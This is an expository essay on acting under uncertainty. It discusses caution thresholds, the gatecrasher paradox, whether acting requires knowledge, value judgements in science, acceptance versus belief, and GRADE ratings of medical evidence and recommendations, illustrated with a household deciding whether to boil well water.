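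Another difficulty with linking caution to the stakes is that the advice can change even when the evidence and the losses per household stay the same. Suppose that 10,000 households each put the chance of contamination at 0.01, based on the same guess. Each might consider its own stakes low enough to use that figure and drink the water unboiled. A council deciding for all of them faces much higher stakes, so it might use the range from 0.002 to 0.05 and tell everyone to boil their water. The council could say that if the guess is wrong, it is probably wrong for every well at once. That is a good reason for concern, but a council that especially dislikes large losses can include that dislike in its utilities and still use 0.01.

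In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that economists haven't shown that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to ambiguity. He thinks people should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. The household can do this by comparing boiling with not boiling across the plausible probabilities, without treating the worst one as true.

### Who sets the level of caution

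Hill's model does not determine how much confidence a particular decision needs. He imagines two people, Ann and Bob, who have the same confidence ranking and are considering a bet that pays $1 billion if a ball drawn from the unsampled urn is black. Ann uses every probability from 0 to 1, while Bob uses only those from 0.25 to 0.75. Under maximin, the bet is worth nothing to Ann and $250 million to Bob.

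Hill says that Ann and Bob have the same beliefs but different attitudes to relying on them. An ordinary set of probabilities wouldn't show whether Bob knew more than Ann or was just bolder. Separating beliefs from these attitudes is useful in public decisions, because scientists can supply the confidence ranking and leave elected officials to decide how cautious to be. The scientists can rank their confidence without attaching numbers to it, for example by saying they are surer that one event is more than 50% likely than that another is less than 30% likely.

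People may still mean different things by "high confidence", as can happen with the climate panel's confidence scale. Hill therefore proposes a common measure. Someone draws a ball from an urn of 20 red and blue balls an even number of times, replacing it each time, and half the draws are red. The more draws, the more confident people should be that the next ball has at least a 40% chance of being red. A scientist could say that a forecast deserves as much confidence as that judgement would after 10 draws, or after 100. This helps people compare their levels of confidence, but an official would still have to decide whether a dam requires the confidence that comes from 10 draws or from 100.

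The objection that the coefficient is arbitrary therefore has some force, though it also applies to the utilities in any decision. The greater danger is that an official could choose the coefficient after seeing which policy would come out ahead. Tribe wanted lawmakers to set the standard of proof before a trial for a similar reason. Officials could decide how cautious to be before they see the scientists' ranking.

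### The gatecrashers

Thin evidence also causes trouble in court. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission, though they issued no tickets and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. On this evidence, the probability that he didn't pay is 0.501.

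Hunt and Mostyn (2019) interpret the "balance of probabilities", the standard of proof in English civil courts, as a probability above 0.5. They describe a judge who thinks each of three possible explanations for an event is less than 50% likely. The judge can't find any of them proved, even if one is more likely than the others. On the same interpretation, the rodeo spectator should lose. But most people think it would be wrong to make him pay, and the organisers could use the same evidence against everyone else who attended, collecting 1,000 admissions after losing only 501.

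A probability of 0.501 is so close to the threshold that a small change in values would reverse the verdict. If making someone pay twice is even 0.5% worse than letting a gatecrasher off, the spectator should win. But closeness to the threshold can't fully explain people's hesitation, because many would still hesitate if 900 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence.

Cohen concluded that courts don't reason with ordinary probabilities, but others have suggested that the evidence has too little weight in Keynes's sense, meaning that there is too little relevant evidence. William Peden (2018) notes that lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" differently, to mean how far the evidence favours one side.

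Hill's model doesn't support this explanation. The organisers have counted everyone, so the figure of 0.501 is exact, and a judge could be as confident in it as in the 1/2 for the sampled urn. Using a wider range of probabilities at higher stakes would make no difference.

Weight could still be low in another way, because the court knows almost nothing about this particular spectator. That is a good reason to rule against organisers who could have produced better evidence but didn't. They could have issued tickets, and rejecting their claim encourages them to do so next time. But Cohen's example is still troubling when no more evidence is available.

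More evidence doesn't by itself remove the problem either. Suppose the organisers also prove that 50.1% of the men, 50.1% of the people in the spectator's row and 50.1% of those wearing hats didn't pay. The court now has more relevant evidence, but the case against the spectator seems no better. Suppose instead that one witness, who is right 70% of the time, says she saw him climb the fence. Combined with the count, her testimony raises the probability that he didn't pay to only about 70%, but many people would now accept a verdict against him.

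If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably have said so, but the count would still have supported a claim against him. The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher call evidence *sensitive* when it depends on what happened, as the witness's does, and they argue that sensitivity matters to courts mainly because of how it affects people's incentives.

Suppose admission is $10 and the court makes all 1,000 spectators pay it. Those who already paid at the gate end up paying $20, and those who climbed the fence pay $10. Anyone who expects such a verdict has a reason to climb the fence. If the court requires evidence that depends on what each person did, people who pay have less to fear from a lawsuit and gatecrashers have more.

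So the amount of evidence explains why a court might demand tickets or witnesses when someone could provide them, but sensitivity and incentives better explain why it shouldn't rely on the count alone. Neither of those two reasons applies to the household, because how people judge a well doesn't affect how clean it is, and boiling its water wrongs nobody. The fact that a tenth of the valley's wells are contaminated is therefore reason enough to boil.

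## Does acting on a claim require knowing or believing it?

The household boils its water without knowing, or even believing, that the well is contaminated. Yet people often criticise each other for acting without knowledge. A parent who lets a child play near a strange dog can be blamed even if the dog doesn't bite, because the parent didn't know that it wouldn't. Some philosophers conclude that people should act only on what they know. Others think that people can properly act on a claim that they neither know nor believe.

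### Acting only on what one knows

In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley defend the rule that one should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if one knows it. They imagine a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone with a ticket reasons that it will lose, so keeping it will bring nothing and selling it for a cent would be better. This reasoning is absurd, even though the ticket will almost certainly lose. Hawthorne and Stanley think it fails because the holder doesn't know the ticket will lose.

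They think everyday criticism supports the rule. Hannah leads Sarah down a street on a hunch that their restaurant is there, and when it isn't, Sarah can complain that Hannah didn't know where it was. A man gives up his health insurance because he feels well, and his mother tells him he doesn't know that he won't fall ill. In a harder case, a woman's husband goes missing in a war. She waits five years, reasonably concludes that he is dead, and remarries. If he comes home, he may complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing he was dead, and he may not accept her reasonable belief as an excuse.

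Expected utility explains the lottery case without relying on the concept of knowledge. The ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $5,000, so it is worth 50 cents on average. Selling it for a cent would make sense only if the chance of losing were above 99.9998%, but it is 99.99%.

Hawthorne and Stanley reply that someone can choose the right act for a bad reason. If a lottery ticket is worth $2 on average and a buyer offers $5, the holder should sell, but "it will lose" is a bad reason for selling. Likewise, a doctor may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to do so on the grounds that the patient won't die. Hawthorne and Stanley are right about these cases, but probabilities can explain them too. Anyone who relies on "it will lose" would also sell the ticket for a cent, so they make the right choice only because the buyer happened to offer enough.

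Hawthorne and Stanley also defend the converse, that anyone who knows a claim may treat it as a reason when their choice depends on whether the claim is true. For such choices, knowledge would then be both necessary and sufficient for relying on the claim.

### Brown's counterexamples

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that knowing a claim is neither necessary nor sufficient for being right to act on it. In her first case, a woman checks a railway website, finds an express at 12.20, and leaves her office at noon to catch it. A hacker has replaced the timetables with last season's, but that train runs at the same time in both. Her belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge, because she is right by luck (a Gettier case, named after Edmund Gettier, who published two such examples in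 1963). Brown thinks the woman was still right to rely on the timetable.

Hawthorne and Stanley would say that she broke the rule but had a good excuse. Brown finds this unconvincing, because the woman doesn't seem to have done anything that needs excusing. In another of Brown's cases, a man finds a shopping list with potatoes on it, stops at a shop for beer, and comes home without potatoes. His children had made up the list for fun, but the family really had run out of potatoes. He can hardly defend himself by saying he didn't know they needed them. If he should have acted on his belief that they did, it can't have been wrong to rely on it.

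Brown also gives cases in which knowing a claim isn't enough to justify acting on it. A surgeon who examined a patient in the morning knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, but she should still check the notes before removing it. Suppose she is 99.99% sure, and that removing the wrong kidney would be a loss of 100,000 units and checking the notes a loss of 1. Operating without checking has an expected loss of 10 units, which is more than the loss from checking.

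Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her house if she wasn't. If her house is worth £300,000, she would have to be more than 99.9997% sure for the bet to be worthwhile.

One of the two answers Hawthorne and Stanley suggest to bets like this is that Liz loses her knowledge when so much depends on it. This doesn't help with a bet that pays her a million-millionth of a penny if she is right and costs her £3 if she is wrong, because that bet is bad even though the stakes are low.

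The other answer is that Liz would be right to accept the bet but would show a dangerous habit, since she would also accept such bets when she only thought she knew. Brown replies that if Liz often made that mistake, she wouldn't know where she was born, and if she rarely made it, the habit would be hard to call a fault. People aren't wrong to cross a road when it looks clear, even though this occasionally leads to disaster.

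Brown concludes that the standard for relying on a claim is sometimes lower than knowledge and sometimes higher. One would expect this if the standard comes from the action threshold, which varies with the stakes.

### Knowing that something is likely

People often have to choose without knowing which option is best. The philosopher Schwarz argues that all they can reasonably do is consider the evidence and pick an option with a fairly high chance of success and fairly minor downsides. He thinks this shows that the knowledge rule is false.

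Hawthorne and Stanley answer that people can know probabilities. Suppose a driver at a fork in the road thinks her restaurant is probably to the left. If she knows that it is *probably* to the left, she can treat that as a reason for turning left, but she shouldn't treat "it is to the left" as a reason. By "probably" they mean probable given everything she knows. If three of the five people she asked pointed left, she could also give that as her reason. The distinction affects what people do. Someone who thinks it will probably rain may take an umbrella on a walk, whereas someone who thinks it will rain may cancel the walk.

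On this view, a household can properly boil its water if it knows that the chance of contamination is above 2%. A household with test results from hundreds of local wells may well know this. A household relying on a neighbour's guess probably doesn't, though it should boil its water too. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss a similar case, in which someone rushing out takes an umbrella without time to find out how likely rain is. They say this person breaks the rule but has an understandable reason. It seems odd to say the same of the second household, since a sensible adviser would recommend boiling.

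Moss (2018) goes further and argues that a credence, such as a credence of 0.4 that it is raining, can be knowledge in the same way as a full belief. On this view, the household would need only a credence that counts as knowledge, with no separate belief about probabilities.

But knowledge has to be true, and since the well is either contaminated or clean, it isn't obvious what could make a credence of 0.10 true. In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of Moss's book, Easwaran (2018) calls this the biggest worry about the idea. Pavese (2020), in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, explains Moss's answer that "it is likely to rain" is true if it is likely to rain, and that there is nothing more to its truth. This fits how people talk, but when two neighbours disagree about whether a well is 1% or 10% likely to be contaminated, it gives them no way to find out which of them is right.

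Moss also applies the idea to the rodeo gatecrashers. Someone may know that a bird is yellow because 90% of the birds that make that sound are yellow. But a court that knows only that 90% of the spectators didn't pay may not know the same about a particular spectator, because law and morality require the court to consider that he may differ from the rest.

Allowing people to know probabilities answers Schwarz's objection, but the household's values still set its threshold for acting. The rule adds only the reasonable requirement that the household's estimate be well founded, which doesn't give knowledge that the well is contaminated any special role in the decision.

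### Whether high stakes destroy knowledge

In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) compare two travellers at a station in Boston who hear a stranger mention that the next train stops in Foxboro. One is on holiday and hardly cares whether it does, while the other's career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly. Both have the same evidence, but Fantl and McGrath think it is good enough for only the first to know that the train stops there. Their *Pragmatic encroachment* uses the term in its title for cases where someone's practical situation helps determine whether they know something.

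They admit that intuitions about the two travellers don't prove this, so they also give an argument. Applied to the second traveller, it runs:

1. Suppose the traveller knows that the train stops in Foxboro.
2. The traveller knows that if it does, boarding it straight away is the best option.
3. So the traveller knows that boarding straight away is the best option.
4. So it is rational to board straight away.

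But with a career at stake, boarding without checking isn't rational. If the other steps are sound, the traveller doesn't know that the train stops in Foxboro.

A critic can reject the move from step 3 to step 4. If people can know something despite a small chance that they are wrong, they can know that an option is best and still be right to guard against error, as the surgeon does. Fantl and McGrath reply that it sounds incoherent to say "I know the train stops there, but I'd better not act as if it does." A possible explanation, from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, is that saying "I know" means giving one's word, and people should be careful about doing that when a lot depends on it, even if they do know.

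Hawthorne and Stanley accept Fantl and McGrath's main principle but think they explain it backwards. Hawthorne and Stanley hold that the traveller shouldn't board because they don't know where the train stops, whereas Fantl and McGrath's approach implies that the traveller doesn't know because they shouldn't board.

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues from how people draw up decision tables that stakes affect what they know. Every table leaves out some possibilities. The household's table, for instance, has no column for a poison that boiling doesn't remove. Weatherson holds that people may leave out a possibility if they know it is false. But it is sometimes wrong to leave out a possibility they would ordinarily know to be false, so he concludes that what they know depends on what they are trying to decide.

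He considers adding a column for "none of the above" to every table, but thinks nobody could fill it in. For example, someone planning a big Super Bowl party would have to decide how good the party would be if none of the league's 32 teams won. That might happen because the game was cancelled, which would be terrible for the party, or because an exciting new team joined, which would be great.

In his main example, two ice cream sellers each park a truck at one of five spots on a beach. Each spot has two customers, who buy from the nearest truck. A seller always sells less at an end than one spot further in. A seller who knows that the rival won't park at an end can therefore leave the ends out of the table, and the middle spot is then best wherever the rival parks.

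But the seller doesn't need to know this. In the full table, the seller sells one more ice cream from the middle than from the spot beside it, unless the rival parks at the nearest end, in which case the seller sells one fewer. The middle is the better choice as long as the rival is less than 50% likely to park at that end. So people can safely ignore a possibility that is too unlikely to change their choice, even if nobody knows that it is false. Weatherson replies that people who rely only on probabilities must explain how evidence changes those probabilities, and he thinks the best explanations also make some use of people's interests.

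### Testing whether people think stakes matter

If stakes affect knowledge, people's judgments about particular cases might reflect that. Rose, Machery and colleagues tested this in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. Each participant read one of two versions of a story. Bob and his wife want to deposit some money on a Friday, but the bank has long queues. Bob says he knows it will be open on Saturday because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. In one version, little depends on when they make the deposit. In the other, an important cheque won't clear unless the money arrives before Monday. The bank will be open on Saturday in both versions.

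The researchers first asked whether the deposit was important, and left out the 22% who answered incorrectly. They then asked whether Bob's statement that he knew was true. Some people might have agreed only because they were taking Bob's point of view, so the researchers also asked whether he really knew or only thought he did.

| | Deposit not important | Deposit very important |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's statement that he knows is true | 85% | 82% |
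| Bob really knows | 63% | 58% |

With so many participants, these differences were statistically significant, but they were tiny. When the researchers analysed each site separately, only Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan showed a significant difference on the first question, and only Germany and the United States did on the second.

The main contrary evidence comes from a different kind of question. In a 2012 experiment, the philosopher Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before he knew that it had no typos. The median answer was two if typos hardly mattered and five if they mattered a lot. Rose and colleagues point out that the difference remains after replacing "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". The answers may therefore show how much checking people think the student should do rather than what they think knowledge requires.

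A later study, *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, used both kinds of question with 17 populations in 11 countries. Stakes affected the answers when participants had to say how much evidence the person needed, but had no detectable effect when the story specified how much evidence the person had.

These experiments show how people use the word "know", which may not settle what knowledge is. Rose and colleagues accept this, but they note that many philosophers have cited ordinary usage as evidence that stakes matter. The results weaken that part of those philosophers' case.

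Suppose Bob is 95% sure that the bank will be open on Saturday, a bounced cheque would be a loss of 100 units, and queueing on Friday would be a loss of 1. Waiting until Saturday has an expected loss of 5, so he should queue on Friday whether or not he knows that the bank will be open on Saturday.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the work of scientists

Bob can consider his own stakes, but scientists publish conclusions for people whose stakes they may not know. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles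 isn't defective. Rudner thought scientists couldn't leave this judgement to others, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their work.

The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey disagreed in 1956, arguing that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey. Suppose the doctor needs a 99.99% probability that it is safe, the vet needs 95%, and the evidence supports a probability of 99.9%. If a scientist declares the batch safe, the doctor may use it when they shouldn't. If the scientist declares it unsafe, the vet may throw it away unnecessarily. Reporting the 99.9% probability lets both choose correctly.

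Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only report probabilities and don't accept hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, and so still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Jeffrey correctly answered that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it, but a scientist still has to decide whether the work behind the figure is good enough to publish.

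A better answer to Jeffrey is that value judgements affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. When a slide is unclear, a pathologist must decide how to classify it. Overcounting tumours may lead to needlessly strict rules, and undercounting them may leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical. The probability the researchers report depends on many such choices.

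Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting unclear slides separately, but they can't describe every doubt about every step. Jeffrey's advice is still good for the final result. A laboratory that tells the household its well has a 0.6% chance of contamination helps it more than one that says the well is "safe", particularly if the laboratory also explains how it classified faint readings.

Statisticians had a similar dispute. Jerzy Neyman, who developed a theory of hypothesis testing with Egon Pearson, thought that a test should guide what he called "inductive behaviour". Someone who follows a good testing rule will seldom make serious mistakes in the long run, and doesn't have to believe the hypothesis they act on in each case. Ronald Fisher objected in 1955 that this suits a factory deciding which batches to accept, but not a scientist trying to learn from an experiment, because scientific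 conclusions are provisional and may be used in ways nobody can foresee. A council that tests a thousand wells a year can reasonably choose a rule by its long-run errors. A household with one well also needs to know how likely that well is to be contaminated, and neither Neyman's error rates nor Fisher's significance levels give that probability on their own.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

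Neyman's rule allows people to act as if a hypothesis were true without believing it. Two philosophers developed this idea in 1992. L. Jonathan Cohen, who invented the gatecrasher case, described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and *acceptance* as a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can choose what they accept, but usually not what they believe. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial while privately believing the opposite.

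Michael Bratman pointed out that people may accept a claim in one situation but not in another, even though their belief stays the same. Someone planning a building project might assume that every part will cost as much as the highest estimate, because running out of money would be disastrous. If a friend offered them a bet on the final cost, they would use their best estimate instead. Bratman also imagined someone who thinks a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely to be in good condition, but checks only the ladder before using it. This resembles Hill's maxim that higher stakes call for more confidence.

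When someone fills a kettle, the household can therefore accept that its well is contaminated while believing that it is probably clean. Accepting that the well is contaminated is easier to follow than a rule about probabilities, especially for children. The distinction between accepting and believing also explains how someone can sensibly say, "Treat the water as bad, though it's probably fine."

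But a claim that is worth accepting for one decision may be a bad premise for another. Suppose the family drank from the well last week and could take a medicine as a precaution. Its side effects equal a loss of 4 units, and it prevents a loss of 20 if the water was contaminated. If they treated contamination as certain, they would all take the medicine. At a probability of 0.10, however, it prevents an average loss of only 2, so they shouldn't. The family can accept "the well is contaminated" when deciding whether to boil the water, but it should use its credence of 0.10 when deciding about the medicine.

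### Many probable premises

Plans often depend on several claims that are each very likely. If a plan needs ten independent premises to be true, and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that they are all true is

0.95 × 0.95 × ... (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

Suppose the plan gains 100 units if all ten premises are true and loses 200 if any is false. Its expected value is 0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 200, a loss of about 20 units, but someone who treats every premise as true will expect to gain 100. Checking the premises one at a time won't reveal the problem, because someone who doubts only one and takes the other nine for granted will calculate an expected gain of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200, or 85 units.

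The figure of 0.60 assumes that the premises are independent. If they all depend on the same fact and are true or false together, the chance that they are all true is 0.95. If no two can be false at once, the chance is 0.50, because their 5% chances of being false add up. A planner who doesn't know how the premises are related can therefore be sure only that the probability is between 0.50 and 0.95.

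Hawthorne and Stanley describe a smaller case in which two laws may each impose a £10 fine for the same act. A person is 90% sure that each law is in force and 80% sure that both are. Suppose the act is worth £19 before any fines.

| What the person takes for granted | Expected fines | Net value of the act |
|---|---|---|
| Neither law | £18.00 | £1.00 |
| One of the laws | £18.89 | £0.11 |
| Both laws | £20.00 | −£1.00 |

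Taking both laws for granted reverses the choice, though taking only one for granted doesn't change it. Hawthorne and Stanley use the case against Fantl and McGrath, whose framework seems to let the person know that each law is in force without knowing that both are. Hawthorne and Stanley want people to be able to combine what they know, so they treat anything known as having a probability of 1. That saves the principle, but then someone who is only 90% sure of each law doesn't know that either is in force.

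The same reasoning suggests a limit on acceptance. It is safe to treat several premises as true if doing so leads to the same choice as using their joint probability. Nobody can check this for every assumption, but a planner can check the few that would do the most harm if they were false.

### What commitment does to belief

People may become more confident in a claim after acting on it, even though acceptance is not meant to change belief. In a study reported in 1968, the psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster asked 69 people who were about to place a $2 bet at a Canadian racetrack, and 72 others who had just placed one, to rate their horse's chance of winning on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 3.48 before betting, about a "fair" chance, and 4.81 afterwards, close to a "good" chance. Knox and Inkster found a similar difference at a harness-racing track.

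Knox and Inkster thought that people who had committed their money wanted to feel they had chosen well. But they compared different people before and after betting, and some of those who had just paid may have wanted to sound consistent. In 1977, Younger, Walker and Arrowood found the same pattern among people playing games of chance at a Canadian fair. These players had nothing useful to learn at the last moment, so late information is a less likely explanation for the pattern. In 2004, Brownstein, Read and Simon found that people choosing a racehorse began to rate their eventual choice more favourably before they had committed to it. Making up their minds may therefore raise people's confidence even before they pay any money.

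The size of the effect in more serious decisions is uncertain, but even a small change could matter when an estimate is near the threshold for acting differently. Suppose someone thinks a well is 3% likely to be contaminated but drinks the water unboiled one morning because they are in a hurry. If they then lower their estimate to 1.5% without new evidence, they will think it right to stop boiling the water altogether. Writing down the estimate and the reasons for it before choosing would make such a change easier to notice.

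### Sounding confident

People may also exaggerate their confidence because they think others want certainty. In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether people do want it, in 11 studies where 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, such as sports matches. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, gave a numerical probability, or said one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

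People might react differently to uncertainty from a doctor or an engineer, because sports fans already know that nobody can be certain of a result. Even so, the studies suggest that advisers can state their uncertainty without losing trust if they do so clearly. An adviser who says "There's a 10% chance that the well is contaminated, so boil the water" is uncertain about the well but confident about what to do. One who says only "I'm not sure about the well" gives the household little to act on.

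Julia Galef makes a related distinction in *The Scout Mindset*, a 2021 book about reasoning. *Epistemic confidence* is how sure someone is of what is true, and *social confidence* is how self-assured they seem. Her examples include Jeff Bezos, who told early investors in Amazon that they would probably lose their money but still persuaded many to invest. His example shows that someone can speak with assurance while saying that failure is likely. It doesn't show that such honesty usually works, since investors may have turned away other founders who were just as frank.

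The writer Nate Soares describes something similar in his own thinking, which he calls "confidence all the way up". Friends found him very sure of himself, although he usually gave probabilities and pointed out flaws in his arguments. He explains that when he doubts a claim, he trusts his analysis of it. When he doubts the analysis, he trusts his way of reasoning, and when he doubts that, he trusts his friends and other safeguards to make him notice mistakes. He admits that these may fail too, and expects to fail if they do.

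This attitude can help people who are so worried about being wrong that they do nothing. But trust in one's reasoning or friends needs evidence as much as trust in a claim does. Suppose someone's analysis is wrong 20% of the time. If their friends catch 90% of the errors, 2% of the analyses will contain an unnoticed error. If the friends share the person's blind spots and catch only 30%, the figure is 14%, though the person might feel just as confident.

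Soares says that eight of the ten most competent people he has met seem to think this way. That would be better evidence if he also said how common the attitude is among less competent people, many of whom may also trust their own reasoning. A record of past forecasts would be more useful because it could show whether events that someone called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

He also writes that uncertainty is no reason to "proceed at half speed". This is good advice for someone who has found the best option and hesitates only because it might turn out badly. But uncertainty can make a cautious option the best one, as it did when Jill had to choose among three drugs for her patient.

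## How medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis report the two separately

Many organisations that advise doctors and governments have written rules for reporting uncertainty, so that readers can tell a doubt about the facts from a doubt about what to do. Medical guideline panels rate their evidence on one scale and their advice on another. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts usually leave the advice to others, but they try to report the probability of a claim separately from the quality of the evidence for it.

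### Rating evidence and advice in medicine

Many medical organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), write guidelines using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which a working group began developing in 2000. Earlier systems often merged the quality of the evidence for a treatment with the strength of the advice to use it. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls separating the two the "defining feature" of GRADE.

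A panel first rates the certainty of the evidence about a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. In the *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on back pain, high certainty means strong confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low certainty means the two probably differ substantially.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't choose who gets the treatment, starts at low. Five problems can lower the rating:

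- **Risk of bias.** The studies had flaws, such as letting patients know which treatment they were getting.
- **Inconsistency.** Different studies found different effects.
- **Indirectness.** The patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones that matter.
- **Imprecision.** The studies were too small to pin down the effect.
- **Publication bias.** Studies with disappointing results may never have appeared.

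The rating can also rise if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect instead of exaggerating it.

The panel then recommends for or against the treatment and labels the recommendation strong or conditional (called "weak" in older documents). *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* explains that all or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number wouldn't, so doctors should take time to find out what each patient wants.

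In *GRADE guidelines*, Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) say that the strength of a recommendation depends on the balance of good and bad effects, the certainty of the evidence, what patients value and how much those values vary, and cost. Panels with the same evidence can therefore make different recommendations. For example, a year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States, four nurses' salaries in Poland and 20 in China.

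Strong evidence doesn't always lead to a strong recommendation. Several trials provide high-certainty evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends the lives of people with one type of inoperable lung cancer by a few months on average. But chemotherapy has unpleasant side effects, and patients differ in how they weigh these against living a little longer. The handbook therefore suggests that a panel might make only a weak recommendation.

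The strength of a recommendation mostly reflects how many patients the advice suits. One patient may accept almost any side effect for a few more months of life, while another may want most to avoid nausea. Both can be sure what to choose, and a "conditional" recommendation doesn't mean that either should hesitate.

Hormone replacement therapy shows what can happen when panels base strong advice on weak evidence. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it greatly reduced heart disease in postmenopausal women, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Many doctors took the panels' recommendations as strong and enthusiastically encouraged their patients to take the hormones. Randomised trials later contradicted the evidence of a heart benefit, at least for women well past the menopause, and the cancer risk proved real.

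Andrews and colleagues think the panels should have made a weak recommendation for the therapy, or perhaps even against it. The evidence was already weak when the panels met, so this judgment isn't just outcome bias. Women could reasonably have chosen or refused the therapy, depending on how much they minded the risks.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low, but Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which one may be right.

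| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit when a patient may die | Amphotericin for a life-threatening fungal infection, which is more toxic than the alternative but may save more lives | Use it |
| Weak evidence of benefit, good evidence of harm or high cost | Whole-body scans to look for cancer, which cause false alarms and further tests | Don't use them |
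| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, good evidence that one is less harmful | Antibiotics for an early stomach lymphoma associated with a bacterium, instead of radiotherapy or surgery | Use antibiotics first |
| Good evidence that options work equally well, weak evidence that one is harmful | ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy, when other drugs work as well | Use the other drugs |
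| Good evidence of a modest benefit, weak evidence of catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer, which may make the cancer worse | Don't use it |

In all five cases, according to Andrews and colleagues, the panel would have "a low level of regret" if later evidence showed that its advice was wrong. The action threshold explains this more exactly. Suppose death is a loss of 100 units, the toxic effects of amphotericin are a loss of 5, and the drug reduces the risk of death by 20 percentage points if the weak evidence is right. The net benefit is then 0.20 × 100 − 5 = 15, the net harm if the evidence is wrong is 5, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 15), or 25%. A panel could therefore firmly recommend the drug even if it thought the evidence was more likely wrong than right.

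The panel has to weigh its regret over treating needlessly against its regret over withholding a treatment the patient needed, so low regret over the first mistake isn't enough to justify treating. If amphotericin reduced the risk of death by only six percentage points, the net benefit would be 1 and the threshold would rise to 83%, though the regret over needless toxic effects would be the same.

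The household's well resembles the fourth situation. Boiled and unboiled water quench thirst equally well, and the only evidence that the unboiled water is harmful may be a neighbour's guess. A panel could rate the certainty of that evidence as very low and still strongly recommend boiling.

### What panels do in practice

Strong recommendations on weak evidence are common. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examines 116 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012, of which 43 used GRADE to rate both evidence and recommendations. Those 43 guidelines contained 456 recommendations, and WHO's panels labelled 289 of them strong. About 55% of the strong recommendations (160) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

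That figure doesn't show how many of the 160 were mistakes, since some may have fitted one of the five situations. Two later studies checked for such mistakes in other guidelines. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined the eight Irish national guidelines that used GRADE. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined 12 American guidelines on heart disease and 69 on cancer, whose publishers use their own grading systems.

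| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | Strong recommendations on weak or no evidence | How many fitted one of the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish national | 151 | 96 (64%) | 55 of the 78 that had some evidence |
| American, heart disease | 715 | 232 (32%) | 26 of 232 |
| American, cancer | 531 | 122 (23%) | 40 of 122 |

The Irish figure of 55 comes from the article's text, while its table gives 57. Half of the Irish guidelines dealt with emergencies, which helps explain why so many of their recommendations fitted one of the five situations. In the table, 36 of the 57 were about life-threatening situations. But none of the guidelines cited any of the five situations, so Chong and colleagues had to infer the panels' reasons. Several of these researchers had also helped to develop some of the guidelines.

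The American figures look worse, but they probably exaggerate the problem. One recommendation that Yao and colleagues class as inappropriate tells doctors to work out each patient's risks from a heart-valve procedure and discuss them with the patient beforehand. This is sensible even without a trial, because the conversation takes little time and a patient who agrees to surgery without it could be seriously harmed. The recommendation doesn't fit any of the five situations, but the reasoning behind them supports it. Similarly, most of the Irish recommendations that didn't fit were about process, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

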